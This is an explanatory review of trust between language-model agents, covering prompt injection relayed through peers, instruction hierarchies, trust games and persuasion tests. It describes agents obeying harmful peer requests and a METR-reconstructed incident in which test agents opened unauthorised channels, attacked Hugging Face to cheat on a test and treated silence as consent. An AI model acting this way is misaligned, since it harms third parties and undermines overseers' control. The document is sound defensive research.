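# Limiting how far language-model agents trust one another

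## Agents that act on each other's messages, and four meanings of trust

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers turn one into an agent by giving it a role, a memory and usually some tools, and by running it repeatedly so that it works through a task in several steps. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages. One may draw up a plan, another write code to carry it out, and a third check the code for mistakes. Companies already sell products that work like this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, an agent can hand parts of its task to subagents, which are further copies of the Claude model running in parallel.

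Each agent in such a system acts on text that other agents wrote, so if one makes a mistake or an attacker gains control of it, the fault can spread through its messages into the work of the rest. Researchers have therefore tried to turn trust between agents into something a developer can set and measure, such as a sentence in an agent's instructions or a score that changes with the agent's behaviour. The main obstacle is that agents with more trust in each other cooperate better but also expose more, which Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) call the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Another problem is that "trust" means several different things in this literature, and a limit on one of them can leave the others unchanged.

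### How a peer's message reaches an agent

In an example from Xu and colleagues, one agent drafts a company's budget for the next quarter and needs the cost of a project team. A second agent manages the payroll records, which hold names, job titles, salaries and home addresses. The two agents are peers, meaning agents in the same system, as distinct from the user who wants the budget and the developer who built the software. Each has a system prompt, a text that the developer puts before everything else to set the agent's role and rules. Suppose the payroll agent also has a tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, defines a tool as a program that the model can call to do a specific task. Here the tool would query a database. The model writes the call, the program runs, and the software appends the result to the conversation before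 running the model again.

An orchestration framework is the software that decides which agent speaks when and who receives each message. Xu and colleagues used three such frameworks, AgentScope, AutoGen and LangGraph. When the budgeting agent writes its request, the framework copies the text into the payroll agent's input. The payroll agent should reply with one figure, such as a monthly total of $50,000. That figure is the minimum necessary information, the least that a peer needs to do its task.

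The trouble starts at the copying step. The payroll agent's system prompt, query results and messages from peers all reach the model as one continuous sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Labels mark off the segments and name their source, but the labels are part of the same sequence. A well-built database program receives commands and data through separate channels, so nothing a customer types into a form can become a command. Language models have no such separation because they only predict the next token from the text so far, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A report ("the team costs $50,000 a month") and an order ("send the full salary list") arrive by the same route and in the same form, and the model has no built-in way to tell them apart.

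Training is a partial substitute. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training the company's models to rank the labelled sources, with system text first, then developer text, user text and tool output. In OpenAI's own tests, extra training of this kind raised the score of a small model, GPT-5 Mini, from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user, but left it at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer. So a model learns the ranking only partly, and a developer cannot count on the model to follow it in every case.

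Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer some evidence about why the learning stays incomplete. They trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which label encloses a piece of text. When they put text written in a user's style under a tool label, the classifiers for three models still assigned it to the user with a probability of 79 to 88 percent. The models' internal representation of who is speaking followed the style of the text more than its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the classifiers found the least confusion and 70 percent of the time where they found the most. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches the compatible judgement that labels and delimiters are useful engineering practice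 but not a hard security boundary.

None of OpenAI's labels stands for "another agent", so its ranking does not clearly place messages from peers. OpenAI gives tool output no authority by default, but it treats plain text in a user message as an instruction with the user's authority. It also describes the user label as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply. A developer whose framework delivers peer messages under the user label therefore gives every peer the user's authority, perhaps without meaning to. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, covers peers explicitly. Under it, an agent that sends instructions to its subagents acts as their operator or user. The text that the subagents send back counts as information, and the receiving agent should not treat instructions inside it as commands. Both companies concede that their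 models do not always behave as these documents describe.

An attacker can exploit the missing boundary through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model will read and hoping the model treats it as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV ordering the screening software to approve it. In a multi-agent system, the attacker can also reach a target through another agent. A document that only the budgeting agent reads can influence what that agent writes to the payroll agent. Each link between agents therefore adds to the attack surface, the security term for all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system or get something out.

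### Believing, disclosing, obeying, permitting

When people write that one agent trusts another, they may mean that it believes the peer's claims, that it discloses information to the peer, that it obeys the peer's requests, or that the peer has permission to act. Here, an agent "believes" a claim if it then acts as though the claim were true. None of the four meanings requires the agent to have an inner attitude.

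Belief matters when the payroll agent returns the figure of $50,000. If the budgeting agent believes too readily, it copies a wrong total into the budget, e.g. because the payroll agent counted a contractor twice, and the error is found months later or never. If it believes too little, it asks for the individual salaries so that it can add them up itself. A lack of belief in the budgeting agent therefore creates a demand for disclosure from the payroll agent.

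Disclosure runs the other way, from the payroll agent to its peer. If it is set too high, the payroll agent adds a list of names and salaries that nobody needed, even with no attacker present. This is the failure that concerns Xu and colleagues. They also describe a middle case, where the reply gives averages by role, such as $8,000 for senior engineers and $6,000 for mid-level ones. These averages reveal the team's makeup even though they look anonymous, and if the team has only one senior engineer, the average is that person's salary. If disclosure is set too low, the payroll agent withholds even the total, and a member of staff has to look it up.

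Suppose the budgeting agent writes, "The total is over the limit, so move the March bonuses to April." A payroll agent that is too obedient changes the records. A filter for lies or personal data would not catch this, because no one has made a false statement and nothing has leaked. Too little obedience is also a fault, because the payroll agent exists to answer requests, and one that treated them only as information about what its peer wants would never act on any. Under both companies' rules, the solution is for someone with authority to delegate a defined part of it. The developer writes in the system prompt that the payroll agent should answer requests for team totals, and the agent then acts on the developer's instruction when it answers the peer.

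Permissions differ from the other meanings of trust because software enforces them, whatever text a model produces. If the developer gives the budgeting agent its own password to the payroll database, it can bypass the payroll agent, however cautious that agent is. With no access to the payroll total at all, the budgeting agent would have to wait for a person each time it revised the budget.

The four kinds of trust can vary independently. An auditing agent may need to see every salary but have no reason to change any. Anthropic's document similarly separates belief from obedience by allowing Claude to rely on the output of a well-established programming tool without following commands that appear in it. Researchers also measure different things under the name of trust. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) used a psychological questionnaire, investment games,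 and a test of how easily a model is persuaded on contentious topics. It warns that models may be unable to assess their own vulnerability to a deceptive peer. If so, a developer learns little about an agent's vulnerability by asking it how far it trusts the others.

### What a limit controls, and where it sits

Xu and colleagues name three properties of trust that a developer should set deliberately. Strength is how much one agent accepts another's claims. For the budgeting agent, it determines whether the $50,000 goes into the budget unchecked. Scope is the set of information and actions that the trust covers. The budgeting agent may see the total but no individual salary, and may read but not write. Revocability is how fast someone can withdraw the permissions, which here is the time between discovering that an attacker controls the agent and when its password stops working.

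Trust is easier to revoke in some of the four meanings than in others. A developer can cancel a permission within seconds but cannot take back a salary list that an agent has already shared, and a false total may have spread into three other documents before anyone doubts it. This is a reason to be stricter about disclosure than about permissions that someone can cancel in time, at least where the data are sensitive. It is also a reason to be careful with a single trust level, a setting usually between 0 and 1 and written τ, which Xu and colleagues vary in their experiment. A value of 0.5 could describe two different policies, one in which an agent half believes its peer and one in which it shares half of what it has.

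A limit on trust can be set in several places, and the easiest to add is a sentence in the prompt. In the role descriptions that Xu and colleagues wrote for their experiment, one version has the agent trust an employee named Jay very much and the other has it not trust him at all. Such a sentence can affect what the agent believes, what it discloses and which instructions it follows, but it doesn't enforce any of these because it is more text in the same stream as everything else the agent reads.

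A weight is a number attached to an agent's answer when a system combines several answers to the same question. If three agents estimate the team's cost, the payroll agent's figure might count for more than the other two put together. Weights affect only belief, not what the payroll agent sends out.

Some systems use thresholds, dropping a message or refusing a request when a score passes a fixed value. He, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe one in *To trust or not to trust*. Their system scores each message between agents for violations of factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, freedom from bias, clarity and quality of language, and filters out a message that exceeds the threshold on any of them. It also keeps a record for each sender, so that it can restrict or isolate an agent with repeated violations. These criteria are sensible for judging a claim but less useful for judging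 a request, because none of them covers whether the sender is entitled to what it requests. A clear, fluent and relevant request for the home addresses of the project team could pass all six.

The least selective measure is to have the framework stop delivering one agent's messages to another. This blocks orders and false claims, but also every useful message. It doesn't protect a password that the peer already has, and it doesn't close any path through a third agent.

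Two older principles of computer security can guide how tight such limits should be. Under least privilege, each party gets only the permissions its current task needs. Applied strictly, this would give the budgeting agent access to one query that returns one sum. Under zero trust, no request is accepted because of where it comes from, so the software checks every request, including those from inside the company's own system. Neither principle depends on an estimate of the peer's character, which is their main advantage when such estimates are poor.

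David C passes on a related rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A budgeting agent that has just read a supplier's invoice would then have no more access to the payroll than the supplier has. The rule is appealingly simple but also severe, since many agents are useful because they read outside material and act on it.

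### Trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Trust, in any of its four meanings, is something the relying agent does, while trustworthiness is a property of the peer that depends on how often its figures are right, whether it keeps data confidential, and whether an attacker controls it. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, borrow a finer distinction from psychology between how trustworthy a partner seems and the willingness to depend on it. An agent can judge its peer correctly and still depend on it too much or too little.

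Calibrated trust means reliance that fits both the evidence about the peer and the costs of being wrong. A small calculation shows why the costs belong in the definition. Let *p* be the probability that the payroll agent's total is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong total goes through, and *c* the cost of a check that would catch any error. Checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If one in fifty of the payroll agent's totals is wrong and an error costs $1,000 to repair, the expected loss per total is $20, so a $30 check isn't worth it. If the same total goes into a contract where an error costs $10,000, the expected loss is $200 and the check is worth it. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, so a trust score based only on its record can't determine whether to check the total.

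Chu and Huang built a test on this idea. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, verify, assist or take over. Each scenario specifies how the partners perform and what every action costs, so the best action at each step can be computed exactly. The best action has the lowest expected cost over the rest of the interaction, including the value of what the model would learn. Of seven models, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose a best action at all three stages in 96.9 percent of scenarios, and the weakest, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5 percent.

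The models often erred by being too cautious, and gullibility was not their main error. In 32 scenarios the best course was to skip a paid check on a partner, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought the check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a trial of one partner that lowered their expected later loss by only 0.046. Across all models, 61 of the 108 needless checks could not have reduced later costs, even if the checks had been free. In a separate set of 36 paired histories, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decision whenever the evidence called for a change and kept it otherwise, yet it chose the best action in both histories in only 86.1 percent of pairs. It responded to bad news about a partner with more protection than the news justified.

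A good estimate of a peer's reliability does not guarantee a good decision. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that, on one set of questions, most of the models it tested used past interactions to identify the most reliable of several peers more than 90 percent of the time. On a harder set, small models with four and eight billion parameters fell to between 40 and 52.5 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. When Chu and Huang gave their models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios, some errors disappeared but new ones appeared. They ran each scenario once, and they devised the scenarios themselves and stated the rules and costs in the prompt. Deployed agents rarely have that much information, so they may well perform worse.

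### What changed with free text

The idea of estimating a peer's trustworthiness from its record is much older than language models. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings reviewed the field in 2004 in *Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, when "agent" meant a program that might, for instance, buy and sell for its owner. Researchers gave such programs ways to learn from their own dealings and collect ratings from others, and formulas for turning the results into a reputation. They also designed rules of exchange, such as auction formats, that gave agents nothing to gain by lying. Researchers have since reused the reputation formulas for language-model agents.

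In those systems the designer usually fixed in advance what a message could contain, such as an offer, a price or a delivery date. The main uncertainty was whether the partner would do what it had agreed to. A price field could not carry an order to alter a database, because the receiving program could not read it as an order. Free text removes that protection. In one sentence, the budgeting agent can now state a figure, ask for a document, and claim that the finance director has approved the request, and the payroll agent's model processes all of it together. A reputation earned by accurate figures is not evidence that the claim of approval is true.

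An honest peer can be wrong. Suppose the payroll database lacks last month's hires, so the payroll agent reports $50,000 when the true total is $58,000. Its password is valid, its request history is clean, and it has disclosed exactly what it should, so least privilege and zero trust don't catch the error. Only a limit on belief helps, such as checking the figure against a second source. Isolating the payroll agent as an offender would make things worse if no one else has the data.

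A compromised peer that is usually right calls for nearly the opposite treatment. Suppose an attacker controls the budgeting agent and has it make 49 ordinary requests for totals before it asks for the home addresses. Its record is perfect up to that point, so any score based on that record will favour it. Limits on scope still work, because the budgeting task doesn't need addresses, regardless of who asks or how well they have behaved. Good conduct over harmless requests is also little evidence of how an agent will behave when it could obtain something valuable. Chu and Huang make a similar point when they note that a partner's success under guidance is weak evidence of what it can do alone.

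The hardest case is a reliable peer that relays a bad message. The budgeting agent, which no one has tampered with, reads a supplier's invoice containing a hidden instruction to collect staff addresses "for tax verification". It rewords the request and sends it to the payroll agent. In this case of relayed trust, the payroll agent extends its trust in a genuine peer with a good record to a request that came from a stranger. Checking the sender's identity cannot detect this. The rewording makes the problem worse because it removes any label marking the text as external and makes it read like an ordinary request from a peer. If Ye and colleagues are right, models identify a speaker by this kind of style.

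A tight scope would again keep the addresses safe. If the injected request falls within scope, though, the system has to track where the text came from through every rewording and apply the limits set for the supplier. A scoring system that penalises bad behaviour would lower the budgeting agent's score here, but the invoice would stay in the shared folder for the next agent to read.

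## How far models believe and obey other agents when nothing limits it

To judge whether a limit on trust works, a developer first needs to know how agents treat each other without one. In the payroll example, the developer would need to know how readily the payroll agent acts on a request because a peer sent it, and how readily the budgeting agent accepts a figure. Researchers have tested models with harmful requests, money games from experimental economics and attempts at persuasion. An incident in July 2026, in which hundreds of agents took work from one another, also provides evidence. A model that is wary with money can still be easy to talk out of an answer, so the results don't place models on a single scale from gullible to suspicious.

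### The same harmful request from a user, a document and a peer

In 2025, security researchers tested whether models would run a harmful program on request. They gave each model a tool for running commands on a computer and varied where the request came from. In some tests, the user made the request. In others, it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. In the rest, another agent read such a document and passed the request on, much as the budgeting agent did with the instruction in the supplier's invoice.

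The first version of their preprint covered 17 models, with one yes-or-no result for each model and route. Seven models complied with the user, nine with the document and 14 with the peer. Of the ten that refused the user, eight complied with the peer, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and the larger Llama models. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with the user and the document but refused the peer.

A later version, with 18 models, has much higher figures. All 18 complied with a peer, and 17 with a user. Much of the increase seems to come from a change of method. The researchers now sent each model six variants of the request by each route, and their totals count a model as vulnerable if it complied with even one of the six.

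Single attempts allow a fairer comparison. Each route had 108 attempts (18 models times six variants). The last column below comes from adding up the published results for each model.

| Source of the request | Models that complied, first version | Models that complied, later version | Single attempts that succeeded, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 41% | 94% | about 74% |
| Document | 53% | 83% | about 58% |
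| Peer | 82% | 100% | about 81% |

On this count, models still complied more often with peers than with users, but only by about seven percentage points. The difference was largest for models that often refused users. Claude 4 Opus complied with two of six requests from a user and five of six from a peer, Claude 4 Sonnet with one and four, and Llama 4 with none and four. Several models that always complied with the user were slightly less compliant with a peer. So a developer who picks a model for its record of refusing harmful user requests may get less protection when the requests come from other agents.

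The sender's identity may not explain the whole difference, for two reasons. First, the developer had already given peers a legitimate role in the peer test by telling the agent, in the system prompt, that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. Second, requests from users and documents came with conspicuous pressure to act at once, while the peer in the published exchange simply passed on the command, so there were fewer signs of manipulation for a model trained to notice them. A cleaner test would keep the system prompt and the message the same and change only the label on the sender.

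The damage also depended on the tool. When the researchers repeated the test on three models, no peer request succeeded with a tool built for one narrow job, but requests succeeded again with a tool that had broader options. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What models expect from a partner in a trust game

Few requests between agents are as stark as an order to run a harmful program. More often, one agent has to decide how much to risk on another that may or may not do its part. Economists study this decision with the trust game. Two players each receive, say, $10. The first player sends the second an amount *x*, and the experimenter multiplies it by a factor *m*, usually 3. The second player then returns an amount *y*, which can be zero. The amount sent is a measure of trust, and the share returned,

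*r* = *y* / (*m* × *x*),

is a measure of trustworthiness. If the first player sends $5, the second receives $15. If the second then returns $6, *r* is 0.4 and the first player has gained a dollar. With tripling, sending money pays only if *r* is above one third.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, used the game to find what share 20 models expect an unknown partner to return. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what share the second player would return next. They then simulated five new exchanges at the predicted share, showed the model those, and continued for 30 rounds. Because the model sees only five exchanges at a time, the influence of the starting examples fades and its predictions come to reflect its own expectation.

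The mathematics of an ideal learner shows why. Yan and colleagues treat every dollar as having probability *r* of coming back, and they describe the learner's initial belief about *r* by two numbers, α and β. These work like a memory of α dollars returned and β dollars kept. In each round the five investments were $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, which triple to $75. If *Y* of those dollars come back, the learner's new estimate is

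(α + *Y*) / (α + β + 75).

The spread of results among human players implies that α and β add up to roughly 17. With a sum of 17, the initial belief supplies 17/92, or about 18 percent, of each new estimate, and less than 2 percent of the starting value remains after 20 rounds. A language model might not follow this formula, but the models' answers typically settled within 20 rounds.

Human players return 0.372 of what they receive on average, according to an earlier meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues used for comparison. A $5 investment therefore brings back $5.58, a gain of 58 cents. GPT-4.1's expectations were the closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less than people typically return. The expectations of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two peaks, as if the models were switching between two kinds of partner. Because the human average is so close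 to the break-even point of one third, even a slightly lower expectation could make keeping the money look better than investing it.

It's unclear how far these expectations apply to other agents. The prompt described an economics experiment and referred to the second player as "he/she", so the models were probably predicting what people would do. The elicited expectations were also only slightly better predictors than simpler guesses. When GPT-4.1 took the second player's role itself, its elicited expectations predicted its decisions with a correlation of 0.823, compared with 0.817 for the human figures and 0.794 for the assumption that every return was equally likely.

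*Social Priors* (2026) examined how the description of a partner changes how much money a model sends. It compared original models with two further-trained versions, one labelled prosocial and one antisocial. The antisocial models scored lower on a trust questionnaire. Yet when the models had no record of the partner's behaviour, both further-trained versions sent more money than the originals, and so showed more willingness to take a risk.

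The partner's description still mattered after ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated. The antisocial models then sent $7.30 to a generic person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant, while the prosocial models sent about $8.60 to each. Both kinds of model sent around $9 to a device with an equally good record, so the antisocial models' reluctance did not extend to machines in general.

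After three exchanges in which their partner had exploited them, the prosocial and antisocial models both sent nothing. After ten, the antisocial models still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial ones sent $4.30, even though more evidence of exploitation should not make a partner look safer. If agents in deployed systems respond like this, a developer can't assume that showing an agent a longer list of a peer's offences will make it more careful.

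### Friendly conversation and persuasion

Another weakness of money games as a measure of trust is that an agent's caution with money may be only weakly related to its caution in other matters. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* tested this by applying its three measures of trust to the same pairs of agents. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, which was GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3.

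Before each test, the researchers used one of 24 methods to try to build the agent's trust in its partner. None of the methods gave evidence that the partner was reliable. In some, the two agents made small talk for three turns each. In others, the agent received a prewritten friendly conversation or a system prompt describing the partner as, for example, a long-time collaborator.

The questionnaire had 18 questions, originally written for people in close relationships, about whether a partner is dependable and predictable and whether one has faith in them. The investment games came in 36 versions, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. In the persuasion test, the agent answered 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and compared 1,225 pairs of politicians. Its partner knew the agent's default answer and sent one message arguing against it. The researchers generated this message once for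 each question and model, so the arguments were identical whether or not the agents had chatted first.

Small talk raised the models' stated trust in their partner by 6.5 to 14.8 percentage points, depending on its style, and the share of answers they changed on the contentious questions by 15.5 to 18.1 points. But in games with a $1,000 budget, most styles slightly reduced the amount invested, with effects ranging from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 3.9. A developer who relied on the games would conclude that small talk made agents no more trusting, or even warier, and would miss that it made them easier to talk out of their answers.

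The researchers also correlated the measures across the 24 ways of building trust. The two persuasion tests agreed well (0.88), while stated faith and investment at medium stakes moved in opposite directions (−0.54). Correlations between the questionnaire and the persuasion tests ran from −0.34 to 0.13, which could easily be chance with only 24 data points. These correlations support the warning against relying on what agents say about their own trust, but not the stronger claim that agents who profess less trust are easier to persuade.

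Adding only the fact that the partner was another AI to the system prompt raised the share of changed answers by about one percentage point on both persuasion tests. Prompts that described a relationship had a much larger effect, and a story in which the two agents were mentor and mentee added 20 points on the contentious questions. This is consistent with the objection to the tests with harmful requests, where the system prompt had also given the peer a role. Models may defer to other agents mainly when their instructions or conversation present the other agent as a colleague, as they do in a multi-agent system.

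Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since many of the contentious questions have sensible arguments on both sides, and an agent that never changed its answer would also be a poor collaborator. But it is hard to defend a different outcome when the argument stays the same and the only addition is small talk on an unrelated topic. In these tests, a single partner gave reasons for its view. Several peers repeating a wrong answer without reasons would put a different kind of pressure on an agent, and the strength of that pressure could depend on the number of peers and how reliable they claim to be.

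### Assignments on an unauthorised message board

In principle, developers' written rules should stop an agent from taking orders from another agent that has no authority to give them. A large incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was an uncontrolled test of how well such rules work.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs an incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents that had no permission to communicate. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how to cheat on the test. Roughly 95 percent of the agents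 involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents read this message board through tools, so under OpenAI's published rules a peer's message carried no authority. Even so, one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, which others accepted and divided further. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. METR thinks agents may have taken such messages as instructions. It also reports a researcher's remark that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why they accepted the work so readily, though METR did not investigate it.

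More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. According to METR, they joined because they expected the results to be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent was behind a set of malicious uploads.

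Some of this behavior came from shared interest rather than obedience, since many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved honestly and stood to gain from finding a way to cheat. Cases where agents helped against their own interest are better evidence of obedience. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for candidates with little of their budget left, and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. But agents could also weigh the risk and decline. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

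The agents were also inconsistent about when they believed one another. The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task. The newcomer read that the founder had already inspected a piece of source code, and decided it didn't need to check. The founder also told it that the test's automated scorer was strict about how an agent had obtained its answer. The agents had got this idea from a published paper about the test, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Agents on the board then spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check. None of them had to lie for this to happen, and a filter for malicious peers would not have caught it. At other times they were more careful. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack on Hugging Face only after a second agent had reproduced the first one's breakthrough and posted the result.

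Agents were just as inconsistent in how they sought permission. In one team, an agent that wanted to replace an absent colleague's missing file announced a countdown, waited for objections and then acted. The colleague later thanked it. Another agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and treated silence as consent.

METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and it warns that these readers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. There was also no comparison group that received the same requests from a user, so the incident can't show whether agents cooperated more with peers than they would have with a person.

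Agents on the board could post under one another's names. On July 13, one agent did so by accident and triggered an action that nobody had intended. Several agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, each publishing a key that others could use to check that later messages came from the same source. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Some readers verified the signatures, but one agent noticed a signature, considered checking it, and ran the attached script without doing so. Even a verified signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first posted the key, because the agents had no earlier proof of identity to link the key to.

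## The trust paradox: the argument and the main experiment

Some habits that make agents useful colleagues also seem to make them easy to exploit. A few turns of small talk made models easier to persuade, and hundreds of agents at OpenAI joined an attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Xu and colleagues argue that this connection is general. Their Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, or trust paradox for short, has three premises:

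- The more an agent trusts its peer, the more tasks the two complete.
- The more an agent trusts its peer, the more it discloses that the peer does not need.
- Both effects come from the same change in the agent, so a developer cannot have the better cooperation without the exposure.

This would be a paradox only if the two effects shared a cause, because otherwise a developer could suppress one and keep the other. Xu and colleagues claim that they do, and trace the cause to training. Developers train models to be helpful, and telling an agent that it trusts its peer strengthens that tendency, so the agent adds more detail and applies its rules less strictly. As the conversation goes on, the agents start to treat earlier disclosures as shared context, which makes further ones seem normal.

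The definition of exposure creates a difficulty for this argument. Over-exposure means disclosing more than the minimum necessary information, so the excess doesn't help with the task. An agent with perfect judgment could cooperate fully and never over-expose anything. The paradox can therefore hold only for agents that are bad at telling what a peer needs, so that whatever makes them share more of the necessary information also makes them share more of the rest. That may well be true of current models, but it would show only that trust is a coarse control, and a finer one might avoid the problem.

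### A custodian, a seeker and 19 scenarios

To test the argument, Xu and colleagues ran 1,488 conversations between agents. One agent, the custodian, held a secret or controlled something valuable, and another, the seeker, wanted it. The researchers wrote 19 scenarios: six about companies that store gold and diamonds, seven about a deep-sea expedition and six about a colony on Mars. In one, a warehouse full of gold has caught fire, and an employee asks the manager for the door code so he can help carry the gold out. In another, a manager has dinner with a client whose business she needs, and the client wants to know four things, including the warehouse code and whether the company is close to bankruptcy.

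Xu and colleagues ran each scenario with the custodian's trust in the seeker, τ, set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They used DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama-3-8B (a small model from 2024) and a GPT model whose version they do not specify. Their detailed results cover all four models on AgentScope, and DeepSeek also on AutoGen and LangGraph. No person took part, and the agents had no tools or network access. The researchers cleared the agents' memory before each run and kept the random seeds and other settings fixed.

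Xu and colleagues explain the paradox with a payroll task that is not among the 19 scenarios, but their predictions depend on it. They expected a custodian to return only the total at low trust, averages by role at the default level, and individual records at high trust. Most of the scenarios involve a single code, permission or location, which cannot be averaged as salaries can. The experiment can show whether custodians give away more as τ rises, but it can hardly show the three steps that Xu and colleagues say it confirms.

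They also contrast their design with earlier work in which a malicious agent tries to extract a secret from a harmless one. Yet at least eight of their own seekers have a hidden motive or a false story. One plays a murder mystery game with the custodian to learn a real warehouse code. Another takes part in a simulation and is instructed to use "emotional manipulation" if it helps. So the results mix ordinary over-sharing between colleagues with successful deception.

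Of the four meanings of trust, the experiment mainly tests disclosure, but three scenarios are exceptions. In two, the seeker pretends to pass on an order from the custodian's superior to change a code, which tests obedience. In the third, the seeker falsely reports that the colony's air filter is unsafe, which tests belief. All three still count towards the same exposure score, though it is unclear what exposure would mean when the custodian only believes a false report.

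A developer can therefore learn very little from the experiment about whether a trusting budgeting agent would accept a wrong total. The closest evidence comes from the persuasion tests in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*. In those tests, system prompts that described a relationship worked best when the two agents had also made small talk, but the same combination did worst in the investment games. If one change can raise trust on one measure and lower it on another, a single τ can't represent trust in general.

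### How the experiment measures exposure

The over-exposure rate (OER) is the share of runs in which the custodian discloses too much. If *n* runs use the same scenario and trust level, and the final output of *k* of them contains anything beyond the minimum necessary information, then

OER = *k* / *n*.

Rules and a classifier identify the sensitive items. Xu and colleagues also describe a strict setting, which they seem to have used, where the permitted minimum is empty and disclosing any sensitive item counts as over-exposure. Under that setting, the manager who gives out the door code during the fire has over-exposed it, even if the gold would otherwise burn. The score therefore doesn't measure excess, because it counts necessary disclosures along with unnecessary ones.

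The published numbers don't quite fit the formula either. With DeepSeek on AutoGen, the OER in the murder mystery scenario was 0.96 at low trust and 0.76 at the default level. If each run counts as either 0 or 1, producing these fractions would take at least 25 runs. But 1,488 runs spread evenly over the detailed results would give only four or five for each combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework. In the client dinner scenario, three of the four models on AgentScope scored exactly 0.25 at low trust, which would be the score for revealing one of the four secrets. Xu and colleagues may therefore have scored some runs by how much the custodian revealed. Elsewhere they describe the OER as measuring exposure "on a continuous scale".

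The OER is also limited because it covers only the final output of each run. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that also tracks shared memory and messages between agents, checking only final outputs missed most privacy violations. The OER could likewise miss a custodian that gave away the code halfway through and ended with a harmless summary, so the true rates may be higher than the published ones.

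Xu and colleagues use a second number, authorization drift (AD), for how much the OER depends on trust. It is the variance of the OER across the three trust levels. If *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ are the OERs at τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, *M* is their mean and all three levels have equal weight,

AD = [(*E*₁ − *M*)² + (*E*₂ − *M*)² + (*E*₃ − *M*)²] / 3.

For Llama-3-8B on AgentScope, the OERs were 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, with a mean of about 0.327. The squared differences from the mean are 0.0765, 0.0114 and 0.1469, which average 0.078. This is the variance. Three rates between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 2/9, or about 0.222, so 0.078 is just over a third of the maximum. Its square root, 0.28, is easier to read because it is on the same scale as the OER.

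AD is a variance, so it doesn't show whether exposure rose or fell as trust increased. In one of the scenarios with a forged order, DeepSeek on AutoGen had an OER of 0.8 at the lowest trust level and 0.4 at the two higher levels, which gives an AD of 0.036. In a neighbouring scenario, the OER rose with trust from 0.4 to 0.45 and then 0.8, and the AD is 0.032. A developer who took a high AD to mean that trust increases exposure would be wrong about the first scenario.

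For the same reason, AD can't rise with trust. It is one number computed from all three trust levels, so there are no separate values at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9 to compare. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that raising trust raises both the OER and AD, but their experiment could test only the claim about the OER.

### The level of exposure and its sensitivity to trust

Averaged over the 19 scenarios, exposure rose at every step for every model and framework:

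| Model and framework | OER at τ = 0.1 | OER at τ = 0.5 | OER at τ = 0.9 | Published AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B, AgentScope | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 0.379 | 0.550 | 0.557 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 0.261 | 0.462 | 0.468 | 0.030 |

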